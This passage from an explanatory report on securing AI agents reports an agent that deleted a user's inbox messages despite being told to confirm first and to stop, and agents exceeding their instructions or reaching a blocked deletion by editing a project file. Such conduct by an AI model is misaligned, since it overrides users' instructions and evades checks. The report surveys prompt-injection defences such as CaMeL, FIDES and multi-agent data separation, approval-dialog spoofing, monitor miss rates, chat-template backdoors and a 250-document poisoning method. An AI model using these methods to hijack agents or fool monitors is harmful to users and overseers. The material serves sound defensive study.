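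The company with the office assistant can limit usage more effectively than Anthropic because it issues the accounts itself. An outsider can't sign up for 20,000 of them, so a limit for each employee restricts how much anyone can collect, unless they steal the company's credentials for the model and bypass the assistant.

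## System designs that isolate untrusted text

Permission checks and output filters limit what a hijacked assistant can do. Other designs try to prevent the hijacking by keeping untrusted text, such as a hostile email, away from the model that chooses the actions. The text may supply a value, such as an invoice number, but it must not decide which tools the assistant calls. Parameterised queries protect databases in the same way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The rule assumes that hostile text may fool any model that reads it.

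### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models and a piece of ordinary software. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The ordinary software, called the controller, passes values around under placeholder names. If the employee asks for a summary of her latest email, the steps are:

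1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the summary appears on the employee's screen.

If the email contains an instruction to send out the bank details, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The quarantined model might copy the instruction into the summary, but the privileged model never receives the summary either.

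Willison made one exception for answers that the controller can verify, such as a category from a fixed list. The privileged model may see these because a category name leaves no room for a new instruction. He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

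### CaMeL and the planted address

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in Willison's design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there, even though the attacker never influenced its choice of action.

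Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and also tracks where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a short email task, which adapts easily to the office assistant. Suppose the employee says, "Send the supplier the invoice they ask for in their latest email, at the address they give." The privileged model sees this request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, along these lines:

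```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
number  = ask_quarantined("Which invoice do they want?", email, type=InvoiceNumber)
address = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", email, type=EmailAddress)
invoice = get_invoice(number)
send_email(to=address, body="Here is your invoice.", attachment=invoice)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags `email` as text from an outsider. The tag spreads to `number` and `address` because the program derived them from `email`. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the inputs with a policy. Here the policy always allows reading mail, but allows sending only to an address the company already trusts. For any other address, the interpreter can block the call or ask the employee.

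| What the attacker plants in the email | What happens | Where the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to send the bank details as well | The privileged model wrote the program before the software opened the email, and no line in it fetches bank details | At the program, which has no such step |
| An instruction to the quarantined model to send mail itself | The model has no tools, and must answer with an invoice number or an address | At the quarantined model |
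| A false reply address | The quarantined model returns the thief's address, which has the right format | At the policy check on `send_email` |
| The number of another supplier's invoice | The assistant sends that invoice to a trusted address | Nowhere, under this policy |

CaMeL's tags can also record who may read a value. A further rule that lets attachments go only to people entitled to read them could therefore stop the last attack, but someone at the company has to think of that rule and write it.

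The split also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the company's own computers could do it. The provider of the privileged model would then never see the mail.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Other teams have since rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo and also found it secure, but they found that it failed many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own competing defence. *Kairos* (2026), which also proposes a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

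*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that undefended agents completed 75% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4.1 and 89% with GPT-5.5. Its set-up differed from SecureClaw's, so comparing these figures with the 30% gives only a rough estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran it with five models on AssetOpsBench, where a lead agent divides professional tasks among four specialists. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests used no policies, which can also lower task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

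CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool results it will never see, so it needs to know their format in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output before CaMeL performed reasonably well, and a deployer would have to do the same.

CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

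CaMeL's design is stronger evidence of its security than its perfect score on AgentDojo. An injected instruction cannot reach the model that writes the program, however the attacker words it. The score adds little because weak defences have also kept attack success near zero against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Completion rates also don't capture that an action can go ahead without a person's approval if it passes a reliable policy check. A cautious company would make an undefended assistant ask for that approval.

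### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They recommend building more limited agents and describe six patterns for doing so. Willison's design is the fourth pattern, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | What it permits | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
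|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions | The model never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls first, then fills in details from what it reads | Adding or replacing calls after reading | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, for a later step to combine | The readers have no tools and can't pass on free text | Get one document wrongly included |
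| Dual model | A privileged model acts on values by name, and a quarantined model reads them | The privileged model can't see untrusted text | Falsify a value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that can call tools and quarantined models | Changing the program once it has read untrusted text | Falsify a value or the content of a message |
| Context minimisation | The user's request selects an action, such as a database search | The request is gone when the model writes its answer | Influence which action the model selects |

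Context minimisation is the only one of these designs aimed mainly at hostile text from the user. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to persuade it to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a search for current offers, and the software then deletes the customer's message. The model writes the quote with the offers in its context, but without the customer's argument for a discount.

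Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planning first, the dual model and code-then-execute for an email and calendar assistant. The choice of design affects how much the assistant can do with what it reads. An action selector would let the office assistant open the supplier's message for the employee but not summarise it, while code-then-execute would let it extract the invoice number and send the file.

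### Labels on every piece of data

CaMeL's tags belong to an older field called information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system built around such labels. One label records who may read a piece of data, and another records who could have written it. If the assistant combines $x$ and $y$, the result has the labels

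$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y), \qquad \text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y).$$

Suppose an employee and a finance director may read a contract, and the employee and a supplier may read an email. Only the employee may then read a text that draws on both. One policy lets the assistant send a message to a set of recipients $R$ only if $R \subseteq \text{readers}(\text{message})$, so it can't send that text to the supplier. Another policy allows a serious action only if everyone who could have influenced the decision is trusted.

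A simple agent becomes nearly useless under these policies. After it opens the supplier's email, an outsider could have influenced everything in its context window, so the software blocks every serious action from then on. FIDES avoids this by hiding a result behind a placeholder whenever showing it would change the context window's label. The model can still see results that are safe to show, such as a trusted colleague's note, so it can plan more easily than in a design that hides everything.

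Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when the policies were suitable. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With enforcement off, practical attacks succeeded. FIDES depends on its policies more than CaMeL does because its model chooses each step during the task and can request hidden values, whereas CaMeL's program is fixed in advance.

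Planning one step at a time can also use many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for the version based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for the one based on FIDES, which calls the planning model again at every step with the full history.

### When the plan depends on the email

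Both designs work best when the assistant can decide what to do before it reads anything. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is $d$. The task is data independent if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

where $D$ contains all the data the assistant might find. In other words, at least one sequence of actions works whatever the emails contain. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" passes this test. "Complete the tasks due today on my to-do list" fails, and so does "deal with this email", because the assistant has to read the text to find out what to do.

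A program can handle some of these tasks with a fixed set of branches. The quarantined model might classify the supplier's request as one for a copy of an invoice, a payment date or something else, and the program would run the branch for that answer. An attacker can then use hostile text to choose a branch, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering, but can't add a new one. The deployer has to make sure that every branch is acceptable even when an attacker chooses it. The "something else" branch, for example, could hand the email to the employee.

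FIDES can take into account the number of possible answers to a question. An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A policy may let that answer influence a serious action while rejecting free text from the same email. The protection weakens with each additional question. Ten yes-or-no answers have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, and few deployers would check them all. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether a value let through was harmless or a real leak. They also note that FIDES's own evaluation did not use this feature.

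Computer-use agents are especially vulnerable to branch steering because they depend on the screen at almost every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes advertising banners that imitate a cookie notice and trick the agent into clicking. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped simple banners, but not more flexible ones whose code also imitated a cookie notice. An attack that altered the image's pixels got past even the paper's strongest set of checks.

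### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program, provided that the interpreter works correctly and everything the privileged model reads is trustworthy. With suitable policies, it also stops a value from going directly to a tool or person that the policies forbid. Several kinds of harm fall outside this guarantee:

- False content: if the employee asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, a hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule. A summary of the supplier's email can likewise contain a false account number.
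- Wrong policies: if the policy trusts every address in the company's address book, a thief who has taken over the supplier's account can still receive the invoice.
- Hostile text in a trusted place: if the employee pastes an attacker's paragraph into her request, the privileged model reads it as her own words. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a malicious tool could get round the design.
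- Mistakes by the privileged model: it may misunderstand an honest request and write the wrong program.
- Side channels, which reveal information indirectly: FIDES controls the direct copying of data, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to guess what it read. Timing can also give information away. Costa and colleagues say that blocking every such hint from tool calls would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

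Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss a leak even inside the program. Their example is a version of a problem that computer scientists have known for decades. In simplified form:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > 1000000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, body="rich")
```

CaMeL tags a variable as secret when a line that depends on a secret changes it. Suppose a program changes `rich` only if `tmp` is true, then sends an email that depends on `rich`. If the secret balance is above a million, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL therefore never tags `rich`, although its value now reveals that the balance is above a million, so the email goes out.

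An outsider's email can't make the privileged model write this program, so the leak is more likely to matter if a dishonest user requests such code or the model happens to write something similar. CaMeL's retry loop can also leak secrets, because whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit. The tracking doesn't cover the loop, so a program that keeps retrying could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

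Garby and colleagues built an alternative called LLMbda and proved its main security property in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. The property is, in essence, that secret data cannot change the probabilities of public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. The proof covers how the system tracks and enforces labels, but a deployer can still label data wrongly or write a bad policy.

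### Untrusted text passed between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and protecting each one separately with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A lead agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent, then instructed a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the information to an outside address as well.

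The database agent and the lead agent both treated the planted text as data, and neither changed its program. The lead agent then included the summary in its written instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents exchange instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, so the messaging agent receives the summary as a value that its privileged model can't read. They tested the fix on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model.

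| Model | Attacks succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used this route between agents. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score without CaMeL may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak to test it.

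### Who uses these designs

Microsoft has gone furthest in releasing such a system to developers. It added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in a release announced in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software automatically labels all content and carries the labels through tool calls. Developers can now get the technique in a supported product, but the release is not evidence of how many use it.

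Google has adopted part of the idea in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-model design. The critic is a separate model that receives only a description of each proposed action, not the web page, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. The main planning model still reads untrusted pages, so a malicious page can influence what it proposes. Chrome's protection therefore depends partly on the critic's accuracy, which is a weaker guarantee than a program fixed in advance. Chrome adds other limits, including a deterministic check that stops the agent from opening web addresses it has made up.

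An SC Media article by a writer at the security vendor Sophos, published in April 2026 or later, says that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design. It names Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, all of which write code. These designs are a particularly poor fit for coding, because an agent fixing a bug has to read the program and its error messages before it can decide what to change.

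The drop in completed tasks is probably the main obstacle for other products too. Deployers would also have to describe every tool's output, label their data and write policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain those policies and can tire of frequent approval requests. Better models may also weaken demand, since a buyer who sees GPT-5.5 resist every attack in a standard test has little visible reason to pay for a slower, more limited assistant.

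A company can use different designs for different tasks. Sending a supplier a copy of an invoice takes the same steps every time, so the office assistant could do it with a fixed program and a strict policy on recipients. For a request like "deal with this email", the company could use an ordinary agent that is permitted to read the message and draft a reply, but not to send it.

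## Human approval, logging and reversal

If the office assistant may draft replies but not send them, the employee approves each one by pressing "send". Nearly every guidance document recommends such approval before consequential actions. ASD's ACSC and its partners give system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples, and they want a person to review any request to delete logs. Approval adds security only if the employee sees the action the software will actually take, understands its effect, has time to think, and gets few enough requests to read them all.

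### Seeing the real action

If the agent supplies some of the text in an approval dialog, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can change what the user reads. The security company Checkmarx calls this attack "Lies-in-the-Loop". Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Lies-in-the-Loop" Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* describes demonstrations against Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Injection can therefore corrupt the human approval that OWASP recommends as a defence against it.

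The office assistant might describe a message as "reply to the supplier with the invoice" when the address belongs to someone else and there is a second attachment. Ordinary software should therefore build the approval dialog from the tool call, showing the full address, the whole message and every attachment, and leave out the model's summary.

Even an accurate approval dialog fails if the action changes after the employee approves it. *Approval Laundering* (2026) points out that, in coding agents, even a perfect approval decision doesn't guarantee that the software carries out the approved action. The assistant's software should store the exact call it displayed and send only that. Any change to the recipient, text or files should require a new approval.

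### Understanding the effect

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command that nobody can judge from its text. A programmer asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in each project defines what "clean" means, so the approval request looks identical whether the command deletes only the build files or deletes the source code and its history.

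*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some evidently involved both.

An email is easier to judge, since the draft contains most of what the recipient will get. But the employee may approve a link to one invoice without realising that it opens the whole folder, so the dialog should state how many files the outsider will be able to read. She also can't tell from the draft whether an account number is false.

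The advice to word such dialogs for non-experts comes from older research on security warnings, which didn't study agents. In that research, as summarised in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people overlooked or misunderstood permissions, and warnings worked better when they matched how non-experts think about the danger.

### Having time to decide

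When an agent waits for an answer, only the employee's workload limits how long she can spend on the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who approve request after request may do so because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, not necessarily because they trust the agent more.

Some agents act without waiting for approval, even when told to wait. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the context window, which the agent could fail to follow. To guarantee her time to review an action, software outside the model has to hold the tool call until she answers.

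### Few enough requests to read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

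Planting a dangerous request is a better test of human approval. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so owners of real data might refuse more often. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly.

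Yan's participants did much better. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that had an inbox, a calendar and a trip to arrange.

Of the assistant's 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these extra actions. Nearly all of these participants let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, which looked helpful, while about a third let it read private messages.

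Fewer requests did not make people more careful in this study. A second group had a model approve eight of the actions automatically, and blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

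The effect on the earlier estimate of losses is easy to calculate. If the employee catches a share $c$ of the harmful actions she reviews, the bound on expected loss per hostile email becomes

$$q \times (1 - c) \times L.$$

With $q$ at 0.2% and a loss of £500,000, the bound on the expected loss was £1,000 without human approval. An employee who caught 13.6% of attacks at the approval step would lower it to £864, and one who caught 99% would lower it to £10. Removing the assistant's ability to send lowered it to 10p.

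### Letting a model approve routine actions

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is now the default on every plan. In this mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. The classifier reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

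The classifier's fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions, which cuts the rate to 0.4%. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so an attacker can't use those to influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software escalates to a person.

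OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer sees tool outputs. These outputs give it more context but also expose it to hostile text.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that left the exact target or scope unclear. The table shows their result alongside the companies' own figures. OpenAI's figures come from Vaughan's *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026).

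| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Codex auto-review | Cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
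| Codex auto-review | Prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with their 81%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Many of the dangerous actions missed in their test never reached the classifier. For example, when the agent lacked the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the project file that listed them, and auto mode doesn't check such edits. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it saw and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Anthropic has changed auto mode since that test.

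In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The office assistant would pose the same problem, since a classifier could interpret "deal with this email" as consent to almost any reply.

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test of 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. The test also used a fixed set of attacks developed against an older Claude model. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from running a routine-looking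 tool that secretly steals data.

Adding a tired person behind the classifier would help very little. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. A person is more useful reviewing a few serious actions. Help Net Security reports that AWS and the SANS Institute recommend sending high-impact actions to a person however confident the model is. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar division inside the company, where Codex needs approval to contact an unfamiliar domain. The office assistant's software could likewise let routine replies to colleagues through and require the employee's approval for new outside recipients, attachments and anything containing an account number.

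### What logs can reveal

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, so that defenders can catch attackers who are still refining their text. Suppose a hostile email gets the assistant to try to send the bank details to an unknown address, and a default-deny check blocks the call. The blocked call alerts the security team, who can find the email in the logged input and search other inboxes for the same text before the attacker improves it.

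The value of this warning depends on how many failures the team notices. Let each attempt succeed with probability $p$, let each failed attempt raise an alarm with probability $d$, and suppose the team shuts the attacker out before his next try. If attempts are independent, the chance that he succeeds before an alarm is

$$\frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}.$$

Without alarms, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt eventually succeeds if he keeps trying. If 5% of failed attempts raise an alarm, his chance of succeeding before the first alarm is about 17%, and if 20% do, it is about 5%.

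Attackers can avoid much of this. An attacker who practises on his own copy of the product leaves no failures in the company's logs. An injection that the model ignores produces no failed call either, so the only trace is the email in the input log. Teams also need to know what normal activity looks like. Help Net Security reports advice to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning alarms, and the riskiest agents are running during that month. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents' logs are long and repetitive, and that tools may act where the company's monitoring doesn't reach.

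### When the agent is faster than the response

A log entry showing that the assistant sent the bank details at 09:02 lets the company warn its bank and protect other employees. This limits further harm but can't undo the disclosure, which can only be prevented by a control that acts before the email is sent.

The damage done before anyone intervenes is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the response time. If a hijacked assistant deletes ten messages a second and the employee notices after five minutes, it will have deleted 3,000 messages. A circuit breaker that automatically suspends the assistant after 20 deletions stops it in two seconds. If deleted messages go to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, the employee can restore all 3,000 within that time.

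Staged execution applies the same idea to actions whose effects are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, saves a copy of a coding agent's workspace, runs the proposed command in a sandbox without network access, and records the resulting changes. A language model compares those changes with the user's request. The software then keeps them or restores the saved copy.

Caper's evaluation included 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that also destroyed a file, and 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool. Without the record of effects, the reviewing model left harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the record, the same model left harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0%. Showing the agent its changes afterwards and relying on it to undo them left harm in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. Neither benchmark included an attacker who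 knew about Caper, and a malicious tool might do nothing harmful in the sandbox but cause damage later.

Rollback also can't recall data that has already left the system, which is why Caper cuts off the network. An email assistant can't test a message by sending it, but its software can hold outgoing mail for ten minutes. During that time, a filter can check the final text, the security team can cancel a suspicious batch, and the employee can change her mind. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The assistant could then archive mail without asking, and the employee could focus on messages that can't be recalled.

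## Vetting training data, models, tools and memory

An employee who approves the office assistant's emails can't see whether someone has tampered with the model that drafted them, or with a tool or stored note the model relied on. Vetting means checking where each component came from and whether anyone has changed it since. OWASP covers these risks mainly under supply chain and poisoning.

Suppose the company downloads an open-weight model to run the assistant on its own computers, connects a few tools written by outsiders, and lets the assistant keep notes between sessions. The company can check the model's files thoroughly but can learn very little about the text the developer trained it on.

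### Files that run code when they load

A model file is mostly numbers, but some formats can also hold instructions. Pickle, a Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and the computer follows them as it opens the file. An attacker who adds a malicious instruction can take over that computer before anyone uses the model.

Safetensors, a file format designed by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, allows only numerical data and a simple header. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit by the security firm Trail of Bits found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, but found missing checks, which the developers fixed.

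Deployers can't always avoid Pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found Pickle-based models in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A deployer who needs such a model can use a restricted loader, which performs only operations on an approved list, but one such loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

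The deployer can also scan the file before opening it. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 135 kinds of artificial file, 70 malicious and 65 harmless.

| Scanner | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, no verdict | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 20 |

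ModelScan was right every time it returned a verdict, but it returned none on 48 kinds of malicious file. A company that treated the absence of a warning as a pass would have loaded them all. Rejecting every file that any of the three scanners flagged would have given the same result as using ModelAudit alone, including its 60 false alarms. Qin and colleagues' own scanner did much better on a benchmark they built, catching all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagging 0.7% of harmless ones.

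Where a Safetensors version exists, refusing Pickle is simpler and safer than scanning it, because the company then doesn't have to recognise malicious code.

### What a signature proves

A safe format doesn't show who made the file, but a digital signature can. Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be the model's files and $H$ a function that computes a cryptographic hash. The publisher lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key:

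$$m = (H(f_1), \dots, H(f_n)), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_{\text{private}}(m).$$

The company recomputes the hashes and checks $s$ with the publisher's public key. If anyone has altered a single number in any file, the check fails. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format that covers a model's weights, configuration and other files with one signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes adding a public log of signatures, so that a company can notice if a dishonest employee signs a model in its name. IBM signs its Granite models this way and publishes the commands for checking them.

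The company also has to know whose signature to expect, since an attacker can put his own valid signature on a tampered model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can add a backdoor by editing only the chat template, a small program packaged with the model that arranges the system prompt and messages into the layout the model expects. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the edited template inserted hidden instructions ahead of the deployer's system prompt.

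Across 18 models, the trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and the models behaved normally without it. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. The hidden instructions come from the template, so filters on the user's input can't catch them either.

Signatures from the original developers often don't help here. Fogel and colleagues explain that developers typically release full-size models, while members of the public make the compressed versions that people run. Deployers can compress a signed original themselves, or use software to compare the template with the original developer's. Reading the template is less reliable, because the backdoor adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

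Even a signature from the right developer is not evidence that a model behaves well. If the model learned a backdoor in training, the developer signs the model with the backdoor in it. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add information about training data to their format. The company could then see which sources the model learned from, but it would still have to trust the developer's judgement that they were harmless.

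### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Developers train models on huge amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger training sets would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

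They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

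With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of that training data would have to plant about 155,000 such documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

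An attacker gains little from gibberish beyond disrupting a service. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they warn that more complex behaviour might need more documents. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

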